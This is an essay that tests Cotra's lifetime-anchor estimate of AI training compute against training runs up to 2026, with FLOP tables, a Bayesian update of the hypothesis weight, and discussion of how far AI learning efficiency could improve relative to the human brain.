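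A footnote gives roughly a 15% chance that training transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion. This figure can't be used as an updated weight on the lifetime hypothesis, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving before the training run, and training might then cost less than $10 billion under any of the hypotheses.

Cotra also corrected her 2020 price of computation after concluding that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much as she had assumed. If $10 billion could buy almost 10^28 FLOP, her rule's reasoning about what companies would risk should remove some probability up to that point, not just up to 10^27. The correction therefore counts slightly against the lifetime hypothesis as a claim about 2020, but it also makes any given amount of computation easier to afford later.

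### Which reasons would apply to a new algorithm

Cotra's arguments about data are based on the neural networks of 2020 and might not apply to a different learning algorithm. The economic argument is limited in the same way, because companies can only overlook profits from methods they could have known about.

Her doubt about very small models applies to any algorithm, because reaching human-level ability with a model a thousand times smaller than the brain would require a design that natural selection did not produce. Such a design is possible, since evolution had to work with living cells and a limited food supply, but changing the training method alone wouldn't remove the difficulty.

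Long tasks are a problem for any learner that starts from nothing. If the consequences of a decision take a year to appear, the learner gets little direct feedback in a lifetime. But people learn to plan years ahead within one lifetime, helped by their evolved abilities and other people's advice. An algorithm with a similar starting point and similar teaching could do the same.

The continuity argument also applies to new algorithms, but it is more a reason to expect gradual progress than to expect a limit on efficiency. Researchers could reach the brain's efficiency through many small improvements, and the value of AI could grow along the way.

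For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every 3.5 years but reduce it by no more than a factor of 100, from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, the requirement would reach the limit in about 23 years and stay there for the rest of the century, still 100 times the raw lifetime figure. None of her reasons for the 5% weight supports such a low limit on the gains from algorithms that nobody had invented in 2020.

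## Checking the estimate against training runs up to 2026

GPT-3's training run, one of the largest of 2020, used about a third of the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs of 2026 probably used around 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times the raw figure and equal to Cotra's adjusted median. Most of the estimates below for models from GPT-4 onwards come from Epoch AI, which keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

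| Model | Date | Estimated training compute | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | 2019 | 10^23 FLOP | Cotra's approximate figure |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Published size and data |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Published size and data |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Leaked hardware details |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Published size and data |
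| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Test scores |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Hardware and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Speculative comparison with earlier models |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Vague company statements |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | About 10^27 FLOP | Speculative guess from chip supply |

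### How researchers estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can count the operations at six FLOP per parameter per token. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens:

6 × (5.4 × 10^11 parameters) × (7.8 × 10^11 tokens) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Otherwise, researchers can multiply the number of chips by the training time and the chips' actual speed. Chips spend much of a large run waiting for data, and typically average 30–50% of their peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* indicates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At a third of that speed for 95 days, the chips would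 perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

For developers that publish neither kind of detail, Epoch AI compares a model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. When it tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but the true figure was 10^24. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and so may score higher than their training compute suggests.

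Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90% confident that the estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. It uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate in its guide, but gives GPT-4 the milder label "low-precision" in its list of large models. Epoch AI also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a FLOP in a recent run may involve less precise arithmetic than a FLOP in 2020.

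### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the data used for Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The largest run with a figure in Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its research is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure may be a little high. Epoch AI separately estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. An H100 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the chips would have had to average more than half their peak to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the usual 30–50%, the total would be between 2.7 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

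Anthropic has not said how much compute it used for Claude Mythos Preview. Outside analysts arrive at about 10^27 FLOP by guessing how many chips the company could spare. If it used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months, at 40% of their 8-bit peak speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the total would be:

200,000 × (2 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

Each of these inputs is a guess, and the result could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

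Runs of this size were possible by 2026, but they would have been hard to justify much earlier. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, which it also needed for serving customers and running experiments. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), by December 2025 a single site could do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. At that rate, 10^27 FLOP would take less than two and a half months. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of 16-bit peak speed, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in under three weeks. Some developer may therefore have gone well beyond 10^27 FLOP without disclosing it.

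The largest runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better results from a smaller run by improving post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. In the new kind of post-training, models practise reasoning through problems. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let developers cut text-prediction training by a factor of ten without losing performance. In its illustration, developers could spend $20 million on text prediction and $2 million on post-training to match a model that would otherwise have needed $200 million of text prediction.

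These figures cover only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024 and was on course for $9 billion in 2025, many times the cost of training Grok 4. Most of the difference goes to experiments to find a good design. Such experiments are closer to evolution's search than to a person's learning in childhood, so leaving them out makes the comparison with 10^24 FLOP fairer.

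### When training runs passed a human lifetime

AlphaStar passed 10^22 FLOP, the bottom of the range for the raw lifetime figure, before Cotra wrote her report. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, which gives about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the central raw figure of 10^24. PaLM was clearly above that figure in April 2022. Training runs therefore reached the central figure around the beginning of 2022.

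Grok 3 passed the top of the range, 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. This is fairly secure, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 would have to be more than four times too high for the run to have used less than that. A training run probably passed 10^27 FLOP in 2026, but this depends on speculative estimates.

No known run has reached 10^28 FLOP, the median of Cotra's lifetime distribution after she removes values that seemed too low. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that continues, a run of 10^28 FLOP should follow about 17 months after the first run of 10^27, or around the second half of 2027. Growth has been faster than Epoch AI projected in 2022. Its median projection for the largest run of 2025 was about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its range went up to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used about six times the median. Epoch AI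 also projected in 2022 that runs would pass the lowest of Cotra's anchors in August 2030.

How much we can infer from each crossing about the efficiency of AI training depends on the brain's speed. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP uses as much computation as a thousand human upbringings. If the resulting model still can't do something that an ordinary adult can, current methods are less compute-efficient than a brain at learning that ability. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the run uses as much as ten upbringings, and the conclusion still holds. But if a lifetime takes 10^30 FLOP, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, even the largest run of 2026 used only a thousandth as much computation as one child, and we can't infer which learner is more efficient.

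Developers' choices about what to teach may also explain part of the shortfall. They train a model on many languages and professions, so only a fraction of the compute goes to any one ability. A model may also do badly at a job because its training data contained few examples of the work. Where models already surpass nearly everyone, as in solving hard mathematics problems, the crossings are not evidence that machines learn inefficiently.

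None of this refutes 10^24 FLOP as a lower bound, because developers can use more compute than that and still fail to train transformative AI. To refute the bound, someone would have to train transformative AI with less.

### Effective compute

Comparing a 2026 run directly with Cotra's median is misleading, because her estimate is for the algorithms of 2020. Effective compute corrects for this by asking how much computation the older algorithms would need to get the same result:

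effective compute = physical FLOP × (yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency)^(years since 2020)

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run in 2026 is equivalent to one with 3^6, or 729, times as much compute in 2020. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is then equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. At the 30% annual improvement that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra's forecast, the multiplier is only 4.8. Cotra used different rates for different hypotheses, with compute requirements halving every two to three and a half years. At those rates, the same run is equivalent to between 3 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020.

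The table applies both yearly rates to some of the runs.

| Run | Physical compute | In 2020 terms, at 30% a year | In 2020 terms, at 200% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
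| Largest runs of 2026 | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 7 × 10^29 FLOP |

At the faster rate, training runs passed Cotra's median of 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, and passed 10^28 with Grok 3 in early 2025. At the slower rate, they passed 10^27 only in 2025 and have not yet reached 10^28.

The faster rate is better supported. Astral Codex Ten cites later research that found the measured speed of progress varied about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra's forecast was based on matching AlexNet, an easy task with few improvements left to find, while progress on the most capable models was faster. Astral Codex Ten also cites a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's model and a later revision of it implied 3.6-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of almost 700.

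If progress was faster, failure to train a transformative model is stronger evidence against the lifetime anchor. If nobody could train one with the equivalent of 7 × 10^29 FLOP, the 2020 requirement must have been higher than that, and the inefficiency factor above 700,000. Cotra's median was 1,000, and even the manufacturing comparison she used went up only to 100,000. At the slower rate, failure would show only that the factor was above about 5,000.

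There are several reasons not to treat 7 × 10^29 as exact:

- Cotra's estimate allows for a few years of design work, so it may already include some of the early progress. Leaving out the first two years lowers the figure to about 8 × 10^28 FLOP.
- If Cotra was right to cap the gains from algorithmic progress at a factor of 100, a 10^27 run is worth at most 10^29.
- The threefold rate may not fully include the gains from reasoning training. If those gains are a separate tenfold improvement, the figure rises to 7 × 10^30.
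- Researchers measure algorithmic progress on things that both old and new methods can do. For abilities that no 2020 model had, the conversion is an extrapolation.

### Whether AI is transformative yet

The test also depends on AI not yet being transformative. By Cotra's definition, transformative AI would make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, and growth is still close to the 2–3% a year of 2020. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in late 2026. That is about 90 times what the company spent in 2023, but less than 0.04% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion.

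Slow growth doesn't rule out that current software meets Cotra's definition, because the definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Companies take time to reorganise around a new technology, and the best models of December 2026 are only weeks or months old, so the effect could take some time to appear in economic statistics.

The abilities of current models are therefore more informative, and these models already contribute to mathematics research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics tests in September 2026. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

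Models are also improving faster than they used to. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. AI may be contributing to its own development. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month, though this doesn't show that the researchers' output grew as fast.

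Results on ordinary office work are weaker. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The test covered only one small research organisation, but the work is close to what Cotra expected her virtual remote worker to do.

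On this evidence, AI in December 2026 is not yet transformative by Cotra's 2020 definition. Growth has not accelerated, and the best models are still not general replacements for remote workers. AI is probably closer to the narrower target in her 2022 update, automating most AI research. Someone who thinks wide use of today's models would raise growth tenfold could reasonably disagree, and would draw a very different conclusion about the lifetime anchor.

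### Updating the 5% weight

A Bayesian calculation shows how much the absence of transformative AI should lower the weight of the lifetime hypothesis. It compares how strongly the lifetime hypothesis and its rivals predicted what happened, under these assumptions:

- The lifetime hypothesis starts with Cotra's weight of 5%, and all the alternatives together have 95%.
- Under the lifetime hypothesis, the 2020 requirement follows a bell curve in orders of magnitude, with a median of 10^27 FLOP and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. This ignores the skew in Cotra's distribution. Her rule for removing low values then keeps about 65% of the curve.
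- The largest run so far is worth 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms.
- The alternatives together gave a 90% chance that this would not be enough. This is a rough guess, since most of their medians are far higher.
- If the compute had been enough, developers would have produced a transformative model by now, and people would recognise it.

About 28% of the original curve lies above 7 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 43.5% of what remains after the cut. The lifetime hypothesis therefore gave a 43.5% chance that AI would not yet be transformative, and its new weight is:

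(0.05 × 0.435) ÷ (0.05 × 0.435 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.025

The weight falls from 5% to 2.5%. It doesn't fall further because Cotra's distribution is so wide that it leaves a good chance that the requirement is above 7 × 10^29 FLOP.

The table also gives the result for the slower rate of algorithmic progress, assuming a 97% chance under the alternatives that the compute would not be enough. The last column uses the same figures but supposes that AI is already transformative.

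| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Weight if AI is not yet transformative | Weight if AI is already transformative |
|---|---|---|
| 200% a year | 2.5% | 23% |
| 30% a year | 3.6% | 36% |

The result of this check depends far more on whether AI is judged to be transformative than on the rate of algorithmic progress. If AI is already transformative, the training compute required was low enough to fit the lifetime hypothesis well and most competing hypotheses poorly.

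The assumption that enough compute would already have led to success is probably too strong, because developers may have trained models on the wrong tasks or lacked the right data. If they had a 50% chance of succeeding with enough compute, the weight falls to 3.8% at the faster rate. This objection is less serious than it was for AlphaStar because developers have since tried many times with general-purpose models. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 and projected about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027.

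The calculation also ignores how capable AI has become, counting only that it isn't yet transformative. Models that contribute substantially to mathematical research are more likely if transformative AI requires compute within a few orders of magnitude of today's training runs than if it requires 10^38 FLOP. To raise the lifetime hypothesis from 2.5% back to 5%, the present level of ability would need to be only about twice as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternatives taken together. That seems plausible, so the evidence up to 2026 doesn't clearly justify a lower weight than Cotra gave the hypothesis.

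The same evidence also supports the short-horizon neural network hypothesis. Its median of about 10^31 FLOP is only 14 times the largest run of 2026 in 2020 terms. If physical compute keeps growing fivefold and algorithms keep improving threefold each year, training runs will reach that median in about a year.

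## Using human learning to judge how efficient AI training could become

The largest training runs of 2026 used about a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does by adulthood, and the resulting models still can't do everything an office worker can. AI training could therefore become much more efficient. To judge how much, researchers compare training runs with the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. They leave out Cotra's inefficiency factor, which describes the methods of 2020.

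### The existence proof

The argument has four steps:

1. Some people learn to do expert-level work, such as AI research, by the age of about 32.
2. A brain is a physical system, and a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could probably do everything a brain does, including learning.
3. In 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, that computer would perform about 10^24 FLOP.
4. So at least one way of learning expert-level work takes no more than about 10^24 FLOP.

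People become experts using less than 10^28 FLOP, so expert-level learning doesn't inherently require that much.

The second step is the weakest. If matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the argument shows only that 10^26 FLOP is enough. If a lifetime takes 10^30 FLOP, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, the argument gives no reason to call AI training wasteful.

The 10^24 FLOP also covers only part of what makes an expert. A human learner has several other advantages:

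- A brain that stores and processes information in the same place.
- The priors that evolution supplied, including innate rewards and the learning algorithm itself.
- A body, which lets a child choose what to look at, pick up and try next.
- Teachers, and the culture they pass on.

A computer that lacked some of these might need far more computation to reach the same ability. Exceptional people had a further advantage. Byrnes sets his standard for human-level AI at the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain presumably did about as much computation in childhood as anyone else's. But billions of other people have grown up without developing his abilities. To match them with 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to know what was unusual about his brain, or train many models and keep the best.

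### Finding the algorithm and running it on chips

The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not when engineers will match it, just as birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. He concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm that no one has discovered yet. In 2025 he guessed that superintelligent AI, which he expects to come from such an algorithm, was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he stressed that nobody knows. The same facts could support a longer estimate, since decades of neuroscience have not revealed how the cortex learns.

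The brain's algorithm might also run badly on computer chips. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, treats the energy a brain uses, the data it needs and the suitability of its learned algorithms as separate kinds of efficiency. A FLOP count measures none of these, nor does it measure the movement of data. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, as saying that a 2022 graphics processor could perform up to 10^15 simple operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory. If an algorithm needed a new byte from memory for every operation, the chip would spend 99.9% of its time waiting for data.

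Some learning may also have to happen in order. Byrnes imagines making ten copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain and letting each learn something different for an hour. If engineers could merge the copies into one model with everything they had learned, they could spread a childhood over many copies and finish it quickly. Otherwise, one copy would have to go through the whole childhood, and the training time would depend on how fast it could run. DeepMind's AlphaStar run took 14 days for 10^23 FLOP. At that pace, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, with the model processing about 80 seconds of childhood experience every second. A brain-like algorithm might be harder to divide among chips than AlphaStar was.

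### The gap between AI training and human learning

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives an estimate of how inefficient AI training is compared with human learning. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote it to examine how fast AI could improve once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. They suppose that a company trains the first such system with 10^28 FLOP:

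10^28 FLOP ÷ 10^24 FLOP = 10^4

On these assumptions, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

The comparison also requires an assumption about how efficiently the finished system runs, because a company might use more compute in training to get a model that needs less compute to run. Davidson and Houlden assume that the system does as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert. They imagine a company whose chips perform 10^21 FLOP/s and could complete the training in about four months. The same chips could then run the equivalent of a million human researchers. If the company had employed 1,000 people, it could replace each of them with about 30 copies that think 30 times as fast.

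Davidson and Houlden call this a "very toy calculation" and widen the answer to between two and six orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about the brain's speed is enough to produce that range. With training fixed at 10^28 FLOP, the gap is two orders of magnitude using Carlsmith's high estimate of the brain's speed and six using his low estimate. The training figure is also uncertain. If a company could automate AI research with a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2026, the central gap would be three orders of magnitude.

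If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes

log(10^4) ÷ log(3) ≈ 8.4 years

A gap of two orders of magnitude would take about four years of software progress to close, and a gap of six would take nearly 13. Davidson and Houlden also express distances in years of overall AI progress, which they estimate at a factor of ten a year because companies have been adding computing power as well as improving software. A gap of four orders of magnitude is therefore four years of overall progress, but about eight years of software progress.

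Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that once AI systems do the research, software will at first improve eight times as fast.

Whether it would continue depends on what they call r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates while r is above 1, because each improvement helps AI researchers find the next one sooner, and slows down once r is below 1. Their median estimate for r is 1.2, and they assume that it falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so it would drop below 1 about a sixth of the way there. Their median estimate of the distance to those limits is 11 orders of magnitude. Progress would therefore begin to slow after a gain of less than two orders of magnitude, before AI training became as efficient as human learning, though it would still be much faster than today for some time after that.

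Past efficiency gains give a reason to doubt that AI training could become as efficient as human learning. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 100 in three years, but it found no examples of much larger gains over any period. Reaching human efficiency would take a gain about 100 times as large as the one for GPT-2.

### Ways to learn more efficiently than people do

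Human learning may be far from optimal. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it and guess by what factor each could increase efficiency.

| Source of improvement | Multiplier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the model | 10 to 100,000 | People die before a brain-sized learner could get enough experience |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | An AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant learning |
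| Better data | 3 to 300 | AI could prepare excellent lessons and demonstrate superhuman work |
| Freedom from the brain's physical limits | 3 to 100 | Signals in the brain travel slowly, and synapses learn only from what happens nearby |
| Going beyond differences between people | 3 to 10 | Combining the best human genetic variants might add over 100 IQ points |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | Evolution searches blindly, and the algorithm has to fit in the genome |
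| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | Copies of an AI could share their internal states and wouldn't have to talk |

Some of these gains are plausible but hard to measure. For example, each patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately, which a convolutional network doesn't have to do. But Davidson and Houlden mention two disadvantages for AI. Chips have limits, especially in moving data, and evolution developed the brain's circuits and learning methods together.

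The relevance multiplier may discount too much experience as waste. Playing with blocks, for example, may give a child a sense of space that later helps with geometry, even though the child isn't studying AI. Sleep may also help people retain what they learned during the day.

The multiplier for differences between people comes from a rough estimate that doubling the computation in a person's upbringing would add about 30 IQ points. At that rate, a gain of 100 points would require a little over three doublings, or ten times the computation. The 30-point figure is a guess, because nobody can run the experiment that would test it.

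Evolution had little time to adapt people to modern science, which is another reason to think that brains are not ideal for it. Christiano argued in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than any human. He thought a crow-level intelligence designed for science might conceivably do better science than people. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes checked the chess comparison and found it plausible. He thinks a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. But chess has fixed rules and a tiny world, so it's weak evidence about science.

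### Whether the brain has too little data for its size

The largest multiplier depends on treating the brain as a language model. In this comparison, each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter and each second of life counts as a data point, so a person has had about 10^9 data points after 30 years. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a network uses computation most efficiently when trained on about 20 data points per parameter. A brain-sized network should therefore have 2 × 10^15 data points, which would take 63 million years at one per second.

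On this view, the brain evolved to be enormous because the time available for learning couldn't be extended. A developer doesn't have this constraint and could train a smaller network on more data. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, if the law applied to brains, such a network could match a brain's performance with four to five orders of magnitude less training compute.

The published Chinchilla constants give the same answer. For a learner with 10^14 parameters and 10^9 data points, nearly all the avoidable error comes from the shortage of data. A network with 2.55 × 10^8 parameters and 8.4 × 10^9 data points would have the same error. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times data, the saving is

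(10^14 × 10^9) ÷ (2.55 × 10^8 × 8.4 × 10^9) ≈ 47,000

But if the law described people, a network not very different from BERT would be as capable as a person, which is implausible. Google released BERT in 2018 with up to 340 million parameters, having trained it on over 3 billion words. The law's constants come from experiments on text, and a second of human life is not equivalent to a token, so there was little reason to expect them to fit people. Patel also concludes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people are on a different scaling curve. If so, we can't use the Chinchilla constants to estimate how much computation a smaller brain with more experience would save.

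Byrnes gives three reasons to doubt the argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He thinks the brain can store much less than its number of synapses suggests. People's skills also tend to level off with practice, which one would not expect from a learner that still needed millions of years of data. And he thinks the cortex learns too differently from a transformer for the same law to apply, even roughly.

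The first doubt makes a large difference to the result. Byrnes estimates that an adult brain stores at most about 100 gigabytes of learned information. At one byte per parameter, that would make the brain equivalent to a network with 10^11 parameters. The same calculation then gives a saving of about 70-fold, close to the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

A modest version of the argument is still reasonable. A person who could keep learning for 1,000 years would probably become more capable, and lifespan is a limit that developers can avoid. But this isn't good evidence for a factor as large as 100,000.

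### The total and the risk of double counting

Multiplying the seven low guesses gives about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high guesses gives about 9 × 10^13, or 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden think the high total is extreme and warn that they may have counted some gains twice, so they reduce it to 10 orders of magnitude. They then add the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning, which puts the limits of software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI able to automate AI research.

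Some of these gains could be double counted because they overlap. Choosing more relevant lessons is one way to improve the quality of data. An algorithm that can use information from anywhere in the network counts as freedom from the brain's physical limits, but it is also a better learning algorithm. Davidson and Houlden don't calculate how much the gains overlap, so the reduction from 14 to ten is a judgement.

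They admit that the multipliers are also guesses and call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty". Even their low total requires all seven improvements to work and add to one another. Without the argument about the brain's shortage of data, six guesses remain and the uncorrected total falls to between three and nine orders of magnitude.

Technology has produced gains this large before, as when the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. But transistors started out far less efficient than anything in biology, while these gains would start from the brain's level of efficiency. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached any physical limit.

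The total is Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how much more capable a system could become with a fixed amount of training compute. They expect much less room to reduce the compute used to train a human-level system, because a learner needs some minimum of computation to acquire human abilities at all. If their multipliers did apply to such reductions, dividing 10^24 FLOP by them would give between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in between a tenth of a second and 28 hours.

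### Byrnes's claim about a single graphics processor

Byrnes thinks the compute requirement could be far below the raw lifetime figure. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI with von Neumann's abilities at human speed. He allows researchers a few years after discovering the algorithm to make it efficient.

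He starts with Carlsmith's method of counting signals at synapses but prefers lower numbers. He assumes 10^14 synapses, between 0.1 and 1 signals a second at each, and one FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain. He expects a program that implements the algorithm directly to need much less, so he regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very cautious upper limit. The PC's graphics processor, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

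Memory could be a bigger obstacle. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of information, which the RTX 4090 could read through 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so an AI that needed 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate anyway. Cannell thinks training such an AI would take about 1,000 graphics processors because of memory limits rather than arithmetic.

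The 75% figure applies to running a finished AI. Byrnes argues that training could be possible on similar hardware, because a brain does only about 20 times as much computation while growing up as in a year of work. But at 10^14 FLOP/s, a childhood of 10^9 seconds takes 10^23 FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 38 years. Training on a single card is practical only if the algorithm needs much less compute than Byrnes's upper limit. If writing the algorithm directly saves a factor of 100, as he guesses, the total falls to 10^21 FLOP and the card could finish training in less than five months.

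In 2025 Byrnes said that one consumer graphics processor would probably be enough for training as well. He guessed that training would take a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 50 times less than the raw lifetime figure. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they would finish training in about three and a half weeks.

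### Whether learning from less data takes more computation

Knoche thinks training human-level AI will probably continue to require at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer graphics processor can provide, because most known ways to learn from less data use more computation for each real example. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the program that learned Atari games in two hours, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving. The enlarged version would need over 1,000 times as much memory as a Tesla's computer has. Knoche is less sure about the hardware needed to run a trained model, which might well fit on one consumer card.

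This is good evidence about researchers' existing methods, but it doesn't show that learning from little data must take more than 10^24 FLOP. People learn from little data, and the brain's total computation already includes whatever they replay, imagine or dream. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, then human-like data efficiency is possible within 10^24 FLOP.

Byrnes's lower figure, 10^22 FLOP, also depends on two things that have not happened. Someone would have to discover the brain's algorithm, and a direct version of it would have to run with a small fraction of the computation in Carlsmith's central estimate. The existence proof makes 10^24 FLOP a reasonable goal for a future learning algorithm, but 10^22 FLOP is a guess about how far engineers could improve on the brain.

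### Whether 10^24 FLOP is a lower bound

The raw lifetime figure is not a lower bound on training compute, because neither the human example nor Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed rules out a more efficient method.

Even small savings would bring training compute below a strict lower bound based on human learning. The brain spends some of its computation on smell and other things that an AI researcher doesn't need, and Byrnes estimates that leaving them out would save perhaps a factor of two. A machine that otherwise learned exactly like a brain would then need only 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

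The true minimum could be far lower, but nobody knows what it is. Yudkowsky, who placed the anchor for training between a human childhood and evolution, doesn't think the brain sets a minimum for running an AI. He has suggested that a superintelligence could probably design a human-level AI to run on a 286, a chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually design one to run on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes doubts the first claim because a 286 can use only 16 megabytes of memory, which he thinks is too little to hold what a person knows about the world.

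It is fair to call 10^24 FLOP a "lower bound" on what present methods need. Training runs have been passing that level since 2022 without producing a transformative model, so known methods are very unlikely to produce one with less. Even if a better algorithm needs no more than that, developers will probably use more for the first transformative model, because 10^24 FLOP costs under $1 million and they can easily afford more.

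A limit of this kind falls as methods improve. Progress might stop before the requirement reaches 10^24 FLOP, but the brain's efficiency is no reason to expect it to stop there.
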